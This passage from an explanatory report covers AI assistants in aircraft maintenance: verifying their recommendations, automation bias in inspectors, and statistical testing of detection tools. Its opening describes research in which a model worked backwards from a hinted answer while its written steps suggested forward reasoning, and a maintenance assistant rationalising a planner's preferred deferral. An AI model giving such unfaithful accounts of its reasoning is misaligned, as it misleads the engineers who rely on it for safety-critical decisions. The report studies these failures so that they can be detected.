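In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model's response to a trigonometry problem whose prompt suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote several steps, including a cosine of 0.8, and arrived at 4. The researchers traced its activations and found that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to get 0.8. According to Barez and colleagues, the written steps gave the impression that it had worked forward to the answer. A maintenance assistant could similarly work backwards from the planner's 50 hours to a safety margin that justifies them.

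Such tracing can establish more than a correlation, because researchers can suppress or replace an activation and see whether the answer changes. But changing an activation may have side effects elsewhere in the network, and the most detailed methods are hard to apply to large models. Methods that need less computation often show only that information is present, not that the model used it. Most methods also examine one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, whereas an argument about a gearbox extends over many sentences.

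An airline that uses a model through a vendor's service usually can't inspect the model's activations. The vendor could investigate a suspicious class of answers, but tracing how the model produced one answer would not verify the next one.

### Checks that do not require faithful reasoning

The planner can test a recommendation without knowing what produced it, for example by tracing every claim to its source. "Vibration is below the limit" contains at least three claims: the reading is correct, the limit is in the approved data, and the limit applies to this gearbox. The planner should look up the reading in the original record and open the manual revision in force that day, rather than a copy supplied by the assistant.

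Tracing can't find what the answer leaves out. If the assistant never mentions the metal particle in the oil, the planner has no claim to trace. A fixed list of records to consult, such as open defects and recent oil findings, can fill some of these gaps. Tracing also misses errors in the approved data. It can also confirm a claim that is true but irrelevant, such as that vibration is within limits when the developing fault doesn't affect vibration.

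Calculations are better left to ordinary software. Suppose a gearbox inspection is due every 1,000 flight hours, with an allowance of 50. The last inspection was due at 8,170 hours and took place at 8,200. If the programme counts from the original due time, the next inspection must take place by 8,170 + 1,000 + 50 = 9,220 hours. An assistant that counted from the actual inspection would give 9,250, allowing the helicopter to fly up to 30 hours past the limit. A short program with the right rule would give 9,220 every time.

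Asking a language model to review the figures is a poor substitute. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that four models gave about as much weight to sources with impossible statistics as to sources with valid ones. Turning on written reasoning did not correct this. Ordinary software can reject an impossible number only if someone has programmed the check. It will calculate a wrong limit from a mistyped inspection time or an outdated rule, so someone has to verify its inputs and rules separately.

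Input-change tests show whether the recommendation depends on the details it should. The tester changes one detail, keeps everything else the same and compares the recommendations.

| Change to the gearbox request | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The planner doubts that the inspection can wait | Same recommendation |
| An earlier AI answer is absent | Same recommendation |
| Vibration is above the limit | No deferral |
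| The allowance is 20 hours | No 50-hour deferral within the allowance |

Each version of the request needs several runs because a language model can answer the same request differently. If the assistant recommends deferral in 18 of 20 runs when the planner favours it and in 5 of 20 when the planner doubts it, the planner's opinion almost certainly affects the recommendation. If the counts were 12 and 10, the difference could easily be due to chance.

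Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used a similar test without planting hints. They gave models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. They asked each question 10 times and counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between its two questions and the errors matched a wider bias towards yes or no.

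GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of question pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short reasoning budget, on 0.04%. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and answered no to one version of a question. It also answered no to the reversed version, arguing that "south of" had no meaningful sense for places so far apart. Bias may not explain every inconsistency, because different wording may also have led models to recall different facts. For the gearbox, testers could ask both "Can the inspection wait 50 hours?" and "Is 50 hours too long for the inspection to wait?" Answering yes to both would be a contradiction.

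Consistent answers are weaker evidence. Arcuschin and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and an assistant that always uses the wrong manual revision can be consistent. Testers can also miss an influence they never thought to change. Removing one influence may not change the answer if another is enough to produce it, as with the two oil-temperature sensors. The planner's opinion and an earlier AI answer could each be enough, so testers should sometimes remove both together.

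### Solving the case again without seeing the answer

For a decision as serious as the gearbox deferral, a second engineer can work through the case independently. The engineer receives the aircraft's records and the approved data, but not the assistant's recommendation or the first planner's opinion. The engineer writes down a conclusion and the main reasons before comparing the two results. If they disagree, someone has to find out why before the aircraft flies, because a disagreement alone doesn't show which answer is wrong.

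The second engineer should search the original records, because if the assistant chose which pages to pass on, the new assessment would have the same omissions. Even two careful assessments will agree on the wrong answer if the available data contain no trace of the fault, as was apparently the case with the vibration data from G-REDL.

A second AI system is cheaper, but agreement between similar models can be misleading. Suppose two models are each wrong in 10 of every 100 cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about one case. If six of each model's errors come from a shared cause, such as an outdated page in the same search index, both will be wrong in at least six cases, probably with the same wrong answer.

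Different models may make the same errors. Young's hints changed some answers in all 12 models tested, from nine families, at average rates between 20.2% and 44.6%. The four models in *Trust, but Don't Verify* all had the same weakness with impossible statistics. Using a model from another company may therefore provide less independence than expected, and running the same model twice provides even less.

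A more independent second system would retrieve the records separately and use a different method, such as a rule-based program for the limits and a physical model for wear. Testers can check how independent the two systems are by giving them past cases with known outcomes and counting how often both make the same mistake. This count leaves out faults that neither the systems nor the later inspections found.

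## Can engineers and technicians catch the system's mistakes?

In every maintenance use described so far, a person makes the final decision. A qualified person's signature establishes who is responsible, but it stops a wrong recommendation only if that person can notice the error and checks carefully enough to find it.

The main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not report. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls following wrong advice an error of commission and overlooking an unreported problem an error of omission. A planner makes the first kind of error by accepting the 50-hour gearbox deferral although an oil report lists a metal particle, and an inspector makes the second by skimming past a cracked panel because the image tool did not mark it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)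 notes that older, non-AI automation led users in aviation to make both kinds of error. It adds that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, so a figure from one workplace is only a rough guide to another.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an inspector has to check 2,000 drone photographs of an airliner, and an AI tool has marked 40 of them. At ten seconds each, checking every photograph takes about five and a half hours, while checking only the marked ones takes less than seven minutes. If the schedule allows one hour, the inspector will not examine most of the unmarked photographs, even if the written procedure requires it.

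The inspector must also be able to find damage without the tool. Otherwise, they can only judge whether the tool's marks look plausible. For the same reason, they need independent evidence from the original image, and sometimes the panel itself, just as the gearbox planner needs the original records.

An inspector's authority to disagree with the tool depends partly on the paperwork involved. If inspectors must justify every disagreement to a manager who is trying to get the aircraft out on time, but can agree by pressing a button, agreeing will become a habit.

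Finally, reviewers need feedback on past decisions, or they can't learn where the tool is weak. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed British air traffic controllers at work and talked with 12 of them. One said that at least half of the conflicts a warning tool flagged were never conflicts, and that controllers had to get good at weeding these out. Controllers also shared such experiences with colleagues. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an imperfect tool can be useful if its users know where to distrust it.

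This knowledge is much harder for inspectors to acquire. An air traffic controller sees within minutes whether two aircraft come too close, but a crack that both the tool and the inspector missed may stay hidden for years. Pratt & Whitney's fan-blade inspectors did not even find out whether the blades they rejected were cracked.

### Rare cracks are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without AI. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

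Some of these misses may happen because people press the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, the people without this key missed 31% of the tools and those with it missed 10%. Many had evidently seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit.

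Researchers disagree about how far any of this applies to professionals. The searches in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took less than three seconds on average, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and Fleck and Mitroff cite a radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity. But Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners missed more of the rare targets. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, say that letting people correct themselves has not removed the effect in harder searches. Finding a hairline crack is a hard search, so an "undo" button is a simple protection against hasty clicks but probably would not remove the effect. Nor would it prevent misses caused by wandering attention, which Dewis, Hout and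 colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame for most of the misses in their test of 60 people.

Cracks are even rarer in the photographs that an image tool leaves unmarked. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a crack and the tool marks 95% of those, about one unmarked photograph in 20,000 shows a crack. An inspector could check unmarked photographs for months without finding one.

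The rarity of each type of defect also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a phone game based on baggage screening, in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This weakens the case for relying on people to catch a tool's mistakes. A tool is likely to miss a crack in an unusual place because it had few examples to learn from, and people tend to miss it for much the same reason.

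### Parts that the AI marks as clear

In its machine learning guidance, EASA uses a worked example of damage detection to warn that inspectors who have come to trust the tool may examine a part less carefully than they do now if the tool shows no defect. Many inspections exist to find damage before it grows to a critical size, and a crack missed at one inspection keeps growing until the next. EASA adds that organisations' existing safety management systems already cover such human factors, as long as a person makes the final decision. This is reassuring only if those systems measure the damage that inspectors miss on parts the tool has cleared, which requires a deliberate test.

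Radiology has supplied such tests. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with an AI's suggested rating, which was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers chose the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers managed 82.3% with a right suggestion and 45.5% with a wrong one. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. The radiologists were grading what they saw, which is a different task from finding a crack. The same paper cites a closer parallel, in which incorrect prompts from detection software led readers to miss cancers they had caught unaided.

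A short calculation shows how much this matters. Take 1,000 cracked parts, and suppose that the AI misses 5% of them, or 50. If inspectors miss 10% of cracks whatever the AI shows, 5 of those 50 escape both checks:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%

Now suppose that inspectors relax when the AI marks a part as clear, and miss 60% of the cracks in those parts. Then 30 cracks, or 3%, escape. That is six times as many as before, although the AI is no worse and the inspectors would still find 90% of cracks in an unaided test. The 60% is an assumption, and an operator would have to measure its own figure.

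Inspectors can also dismiss a correct mark, as an inspector did with the blade that later broke on United flight 328. If *m* is the share of cracks that the AI misses, *h* the share of those that the inspector also misses, and *d* the share of correct marks that the inspector dismisses, the share of all cracks that go uncaught is *mh* + (1 − *m*)*d*.

| Inspector | Missed by both | Found by AI, dismissed by inspector | Total escaping, per 1,000 |
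|---|---|---|---|
| Works independently, dismisses no correct marks | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Misses 60% after "clear", dismisses no correct marks | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Misses 60% after "clear", dismisses 5% of correct marks | 30 | about 48 | about 78 |

The AI alone would let 50 cracks escape, so in the last row adding the inspector makes the result worse. An inspector who misses 60% of the cracks in parts the AI cleared catches only 20 of those 50, and dismissing just over 2% of the AI's correct marks lets as many escape.

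Even the 0.5% is optimistic, because some cracks are hard for anyone to see. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people searched the same pictures twice for a letter T among Ls. If misses were purely random, the chance of missing a T both times would be the product of the two miss rates. For the 34 people in the analysis, the actual rate of double misses was about 20% of the way from that product to complete overlap when the letters stood apart, and 30% of the way when the T was in a cluster. If an AI and an inspector overlapped to the same degree, between 14 and 19 of the 1,000 cracks would escape, instead of 5. The experiment compared people with themselves, so these figures only illustrate how a modest overlap could triple the number of escapes.

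*Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports a related experiment in which 22 people missed some kinds of target twice in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, as most of the maintenance uses in question do. Combinations tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, but to fall short of the AI when it was better than people.

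*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that the results favoured AI assistance in 76 of the 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI. This is far more positive than Vaccaro and colleagues' finding but compatible with it, because the healthcare studies compared the team with the person alone, while Vaccaro and colleagues compared it with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. A vendor can truthfully report that inspectors improve with its tool even if the tool would have found more cracks by itself.

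*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment for inspection work, which took place at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Under the same time limit, 48 workers judged the same 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All the workers saw an AI's quality score for each board, from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. One randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the suspicious area.

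| | Defects found | Average, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with the score only | 82.0% | 23 |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 93.0% | 26 |
| AI alone | 92.9% | 26 |

Workers who saw only the score found fewer defects than the AI alone. On average, they must have approved at least 3 of the 26 defective boards that the AI had correctly scored as suspect, which is more than 11%. In the crack example, a dismissal rate of a little over 2% was enough to cancel the inspector's contribution. Workers who saw heatmaps matched the AI at finding defects and slightly beat it on an accuracy measure that also counts false alarms. Both groups took about five seconds per board, so the heatmaps did not slow the workers down.

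The result is encouraging for heatmaps, but it is weaker evidence that they help workers catch the AI's mistakes. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for workers without them. However, the AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards (two missed defects and three false alarms), so both percentages are based on responses to just five pictures. Defects were also far more common in the test than cracks are in service, and no group worked without AI.

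Senoner and colleagues repeated the design with 113 radiologists and 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed a lung lesion. Heatmaps reduced false alarms but did not help find lesions, since radiologists with and without heatmaps both found 90.4% of them. Those with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without, though these figures again come from about five images.

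The radiologists did show that people can catch what an AI misses. The AI found only 5 of the 7 lesions and the radiologists averaged more than 6, so they must have found at least one of the AI's two misses in most cases. But they also raised false alarms, reporting lesions in roughly a quarter to a third of the healthy X-rays.

Explanations probably helped more in the factory because workers could check them at a glance. When a heatmap points to an empty spot on a circuit board, anyone familiar with the board can see that a component is missing. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the whole task, but can otherwise increase it. A mark on a fan-blade scan is more like a lung lesion, because the inspector already knows where the mark is and has to decide whether it is a crack.

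Reference material can make the check easier. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for visual defects in video games. AI assistance raised their accuracy overall, but wrong AI descriptions lowered it. Detailed background knowledge partly offset that loss. The equivalent in a hangar would be to show the damage limits and pictures of an undamaged part next to the AI's result.

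### Loss of skill

A reviewer who can find damage without the tool today may be less able to do so after a year of using it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI in the three months after.

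The fall is worrying because it came so quickly and among experienced doctors. But this was an observational study, so something other than lost skill may have caused the fall. The patients may have differed, and the centres did more examinations in the later period, which could have left the doctors more tired or hurried. The study also didn't establish how many adenomas the doctors missed.

The finding applies best to inspectors who watch a live camera feed, such as one from a borescope inside an engine, while software highlights possible damage. It is weaker evidence about planners who read vibration trends with an AI assistant, because their work depends less on visual search. Inspectors could also fare worse than the doctors, because they may go months without seeing a real crack, whereas the doctors still found adenomas in more than a fifth of their unaided examinations.

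*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that hospitals should maintain their pathologists' expertise even as AI takes over more of the cases, because meaningful oversight depends on it. This is an argument rather than a measured result, but it applies equally to aircraft maintenance. An airline could have inspectors examine one aircraft in ten without the tool. It would lose some of the time the tool saves, but it would learn whether its inspectors' unaided results were getting worse.

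### Designs that may help

**Judging before seeing the AI's output** is the most direct remedy for automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance, and the healthcare review found that AI support for detecting brain haemorrhages worked best as a second reader alongside radiologists. But deciding first isn't enough if inspectors can withdraw a suspected crack once they see that the AI found nothing, because automation bias can still affect the final decision. It is safer to keep every mark made by either the inspector or the AI until someone has measured that area.

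This rule produces more false alarms, and the inspector has to look at all 2,000 photographs, so the tool saves no inspection time. The gearbox planner can write down an opinion on the deferral before opening the assistant, which takes only a few minutes. Paper is preferable, because an opinion typed into the request may influence the answer.

**Seeded test defects** are known defects that an organisation mixes into normal work so that it can tell inspectors afterwards whether they found each one. Airports already do this by adding images of guns and explosives to X-rays of real luggage. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 32 students searched for rare letters. Adding 50 test pictures to 150 ordinary ones raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. In another of the experiments, the benefit did not extend to a target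 that never appeared in the test pictures. Seeding pictures of cracks at rivet holes might therefore not help inspectors find corrosion or a new kind of crack.

The evidence from other experiments is less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe compared seeded images with double screening at equal workload, using students and simulated tumours. In their more realistic experiment, seeding raised both correct detections and false alarms, so it made people more willing to report a tumour but no better at recognising one. They advised against a clinical trial. Greater willingness to report may still be useful when inspecting parts for cracks, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

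Seeding can also measure how often inspectors miss cracks, whether or not it improves their training. An airline can seed pictures of known cracks with the tool's mark removed, so that the tool appears to have found nothing. The inspectors' miss rate on these pictures is the *h* in the calculation above. Even 20 such pictures would usually distinguish inspectors who miss 10% (about 2) from those who miss 60% (about 12). However, inspectors have extra images to examine, and the airline must collect real examples of each defect and strictly control the test material so that a seeded crack never ends up in an aircraft's records.

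**A blind second inspection** works like the second engineer's review of the gearbox deferral. The second inspector doesn't see the earlier results. Suppose the AI and a relaxed first inspector have both missed 30 of the 1,000 cracks. A second inspector who independently misses 10% of those would leave 3 undetected, while one who knows that the part has already passed twice, and misses 60% as a result, would leave 18.

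Experiments on double reading have had mixed results. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which it reduced the rare-target problem and another in which it did not, and Chen and Howe note that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. The 2024 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues is more encouraging, because the misses were mostly random and a second reader is more likely to catch those. Using a different method for the second inspection, such as ultrasound after a visual check, should reduce the overlap in misses further, but it needs another qualified person and more time on the ground. It therefore makes most sense for parts whose failure could kill people.

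**Showing uncertainty** takes the least inspection time, because inspectors can focus on the doubtful cases. Suppose the tool labels 30 of its 50 missed cracks "unsure". If inspectors then miss 10% of those but still miss 60% of the other 20, 15 cracks escape, half as many as before. But the label doesn't help when the tool is confidently wrong, and inspectors may look even less carefully at unlabelled cases.

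The healthcare review found that showing explanations and uncertainty had both positive and negative effects. The Siemens workers who saw only a quality score did worse than the AI alone, so a number is not enough. With a label such as "unsure: inspect by hand", the inspector at least knows what to do. The airline would have to check on its own aircraft that the label appears on most of the cracks the tool misses, and count how many sound parts are also labelled. If the label appeared on a quarter of the 2,000 photographs, examining those at ten seconds each would take almost an hour and a half.

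## What tests are needed before the system is used?

Inspectors and planners will not catch all of a system's mistakes, so an operator needs to know how often the system makes them before anyone relies on it. The amount of evidence needed depends on the job. A tool that points out dents for a person to measure needs less evidence than an assistant whose advice could leave an aircraft flying with a cracked gear.

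### From a stated function to limits on misses

The operator first writes down what the system is for, in terms specific enough to test, such as "marks cracks of 5 mm or longer at rivet holes in drone photographs, for an inspector to measure" rather than "finds damage". The operator then lists the possible errors and what each could lead to. The tool may miss a crack, mark a sound panel or file a photograph under the wrong panel. It may also crash and leave an empty result that looks like "no damage found".

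Each kind of miss needs its own limit, because a tool that finds every scratch could have a good average even if it misses cracks. The limits below are invented. The last column gives the number of examples the tool would have to find without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit.

| Damage missed | Possible result | Highest acceptable miss rate | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
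| Scratched paint | Untidy aircraft | 1 in 5 | 14 |
| Shallow dent | Later, costlier repair | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| Crack that could become critical before the next inspection | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 100 | 299 |

For cracks, the real limit comes from crack-growth calculations. Suppose a crack is detectable at three inspections before it becomes dangerous, and the tool misses 10% of such cracks each time. If the misses are independent, one crack in 1,000 escapes all three inspections. But if the tool always misses the same 10% of cracks because of their position or angle, one in 10 escapes no matter how many inspections are done. Independence is a risky assumption, because the blade on United flight 1175 passed two inspections despite a visible indication.

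MLEAP, a two-year research project on approving machine learning for aviation, met the same problem. EASA managed the project, and Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. One test case was an image tool for finding dents and lightning strikes, with a target of 95% accuracy. *MLEAP Final report*, the May 2024 summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, warns developers to consider how the other 5% of results, the errors, are distributed. An operator could accept a tool that misses 5% of dents at random, but not one whose errors are all missed lightning strikes near a fuel tank.

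### Where the model is meant to work

A test result applies only to conditions like those in the test. The operational design domain is the stated range of equipment, inputs and conditions for which developers have designed and tested a model. Carmakers use the term for the whole vehicle. EASA uses it for the AI component alone and calls the conditions around the complete system the operational domain, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain. They propose defining both in tables and tracing each parameter of the component back to the system. For the drone tool, part of the component's table might read:

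| Parameter | Permitted range | Check during use |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Two named types in standard paint | Registration number |
| Image detail | At least 2 pixels per millimetre | Camera type and distance |
| Surface | Dry and free of frost | Inspector confirms |
| Damage | Cracks of 5 mm or longer at rivet holes | None possible beforehand |

Some limits translate directly into instructions for the drone. If each pixel covers an angle of *θ* radians and the camera is *d* millimetres away, the picture has 1/(*θd*) pixels per millimetre. A camera with *θ* = 0.000125 has to stay within 4 metres of the aircraft to deliver at least 2 pixels per millimetre. Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* that their AI detector was more likely to find a crack when the picture had more pixels per millimetre.

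Werner and colleagues also require the table to show how often different values occur, since a range alone doesn't show how well the data cover it. Ten thousand photographs could span every permitted light level and still include only six taken at dusk. Combinations of values are even harder to cover, because five parameters with four levels each produce 1,024 of them.

Nobody has a good way to measure whether a data set covers its domain. Galibert and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that affect coverage and tried methods from research and industry. None of the methods isolated even a few of the factors, and all needed experts to interpret the results. Part of the difficulty is that measuring what is missing from the data requires knowing everything that can occur in service.

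A test set that mirrors daily work will contain few rare cases unless it is very large. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a crack, a representative sample would need 300,000 photographs to include 300 cracks. Using two sets is more practical, one rich in cracks to measure misses and one of ordinary photographs to measure false alarms.

### Separate aircraft, sites and dates

To prevent leakage between training and test data, an airline with 60 aircraft and four hangars could train the tool on photographs of 40 aircraft taken at three hangars before 2025. It could then run three tests:

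- the other 20 aircraft at the same three hangars, to see whether the tool has merely learned individual aircraft
- aircraft at the fourth hangar, to see whether it depends on familiar lighting, cameras or working habits
- photographs from 2025 onwards, to see whether it copes with newer paint, repairs and equipment.

The airline should report the results for all three separately, because a good average could hide a failure at the new hangar. Someone other than the developers should keep the test pictures. Once the developers have changed the model in response to a test, the next version needs new pictures, because the old ones no longer provide an independent check.

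Developers sometimes hope to replace some of this testing with a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. In the simplest version, if training selects one of *N* possible models using *n* examples, then with 95% confidence the error rate rises by no more than

√[(ln *N* + 3) / 2*n*]

A model with 100 adjustable numbers of 8 bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible versions. With 100,000 examples, the formula limits the rise in error rate to about 5 percentage points. For a network with a million 32-bit numbers, the limit is more than 1,000 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

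More refined bounds do better, but MLEAP found a similar pattern. Its bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for the deep networks that image tools normally use. Even a tight bound assumes that the new data resemble the training data. One advantage of testing on fresh pictures is that the test's statistical strength doesn't depend on the size of the network.

### Trials with known flaws

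Engineers have long used probability-of-detection trials to measure how well inspections find flaws. Inspectors examine parts whose flaws the organisers know, and the organisers record each flaw as found or missed. The organisers can then fit a curve that gives the chance of detection at each flaw size.

Inspections are not certain to detect cracks of any practical size, according to the damage-tolerance handbook on the website of AFGROW, a crack-growth software package. Aircraft engineers therefore often quote the crack size at which they are 95% confident that an inspection detects at least 90% of cracks.

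For metal parts of crewed spacecraft whose fracture would be critical, NASA requires inspections to detect at least 90% of target flaws, demonstrated with 95% confidence. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes two accepted trials. One fits a curve to results from at least 40 to 60 flaws of varied sizes. The other uses at least 29 flaws of a single target size. An inspector who detects exactly 90% of such flaws has a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of finding all 29, so finding them all supports a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. With 28 flaws the chance would be 5.2%, slightly above the 5% limit.

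Many good tools would fail this trial. A tool that detects 95% of flaws has only a 23% chance of finding all 29, so its vendor may want to try again. Repeated attempts weaken the evidence, because a tool that detects 90% has a 13% chance of passing at least once in three tries. Organisers who want to allow one miss should decide this before the trial and use 46 flaws instead of 29.

Tests also need parts without flaws to reveal false alarms, because a tool that marks everything detects 100% of cracks. The people who will use the tool should take part in the trial. Koshti and colleagues test a method together with a particular inspector, and AFGROW advises making conditions as close as practical to real inspections. For an AI tool, this means that inspectors should work under the usual time pressure and encounter some cracks that the tool has left unmarked.

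Kompanets and colleagues fitted a detection curve to an AI tool using 239 photographs of bridge cracks of known length. They set the tool to be very sensitive, so that it missed 10% of the cracks and raised false alarms in 20% of images. They compared it with two published curves for human inspectors, one from a trial by Campbell and colleagues and one recommended by the certification company DNV GL. The curves give these chances of detection:

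| Crack length | AI tool | Inspectors (Campbell) | Inspectors (DNV GL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| 50 mm | 81% | 62% | 57% |
| 100 mm | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| 150 mm | 92% | 92% | 79% |
| 300 mm | 95% | over 99% | 88% |

The comparison probably makes the tool look better than it is. The photographs came from routine inspections, so they were unlikely to include cracks that inspectors had overlooked. Inspectors had also written the crack's length on the surface in every test picture, and the network may have responded to those marks. Kompanets and colleagues kept the test pictures out of training but assigned the others at random, so different pictures of the same bridge could fall on both sides of the split. The human figures for the longest cracks are uncertain too, because Campbell's trial had no cracks longer than about 137 mm. The study is more useful as an example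 of how to report results than as evidence that AI beats inspectors.

People also miss cracks for reasons other than size. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) had five inspectors each examine simulated X-rays of a weld containing 105 cracks twice. Differences between cracks affected detection more than differences between inspectors did. Turning a very tight crack by a few degrees can make it invisible on an X-ray. An average detection rate of 90% at one size may therefore include cracks that nobody will ever see, which is how one crack in 10 could escape all three inspections in the earlier example.

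Simulation makes such trials affordable, because manufacturing more than 100 realistic cracks in a weld would be very expensive. Simulation also suits AI tools, which can examine thousands of images overnight. But if a developer trains a tool on images from the same simulator, the trial may only measure how well the tool performs on that simulator's images, so some real cracks are still necessary.

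### How many trials without a failure?

The reasoning behind the 29 flaws extends to any failure rate. If a system fails at a rate *p*, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, that chance must be at most 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If one trial fails, the first figure rises to about 4,700.

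An operator with 100 helicopters that asked its assistant about one deferral per helicopter each month would need 250 years to collect 300,000 cases. The model would have to stay the same throughout, and someone would have to determine afterwards whether every answer was right.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use, and both conditions are hard to meet. If 300 test cracks come from six aircraft, 50 from each, results from the same aircraft will tend to be similar. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cracks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cracks per aircraft and *ρ* measures how similar their results are. Even with *ρ* = 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so the 300 cracks provide about as much information as 51 independent ones. If conditions change after the test, the test results may no longer apply.

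Operators can sometimes reach a very low rate of dangerous outcomes by combining several modest figures. Suppose one gearbox in 1,000 has a hidden fault when a planner asks about a deferral. If the assistant misses 10% of these faults, and an oil analysis misses 10% of those that remain, the chance of deferring work on a faulty gearbox is

0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

A trial with 29 faults could support each of the two miss rates. However, the oil trial has to use faults that the assistant missed, because a fault that leaves no trace in the vibration data may leave none in the oil either, as happened with the planet gear on LN-OJF.

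### Altered inputs

For ordinary software, testers can check whether their tests have run every line of code, but they learn little about a neural network this way. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that a single input uses every neuron to some degree, so one test can reach 100% coverage.

Robustness testing checks whether the output stays accurate when the input gets worse. Testers darken or blur pictures of known cracks, or add water droplets to the images. For a forecast, they can add sensor noise or remove some readings. They then count misses at each level of disturbance. If the tool finds 290 of 300 cracks in sharp pictures but only 240 when the pictures have the blur that wind commonly causes in drone images, the operator can restrict flights to calm conditions or use a faster shutter.

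Statistical testing works with models of any size, and Galibert and colleagues rate it as suitable for exploring unusual cases. It guarantees nothing about disturbances that nobody tested, and no test programme can cover every possible image. Conditions also occur together in real use, so a tool that copes with dim light and with a wet surface separately may still fail on a wet surface in dim light.

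### Mathematical proof

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once, by proving that a network's output stays within a limit for every input in a given range. Consider a tiny network that calculates risk from vibration *v* and temperature *t*, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

risk = max(0, 2*v* − *t*) + max(0, *t* − *v*)

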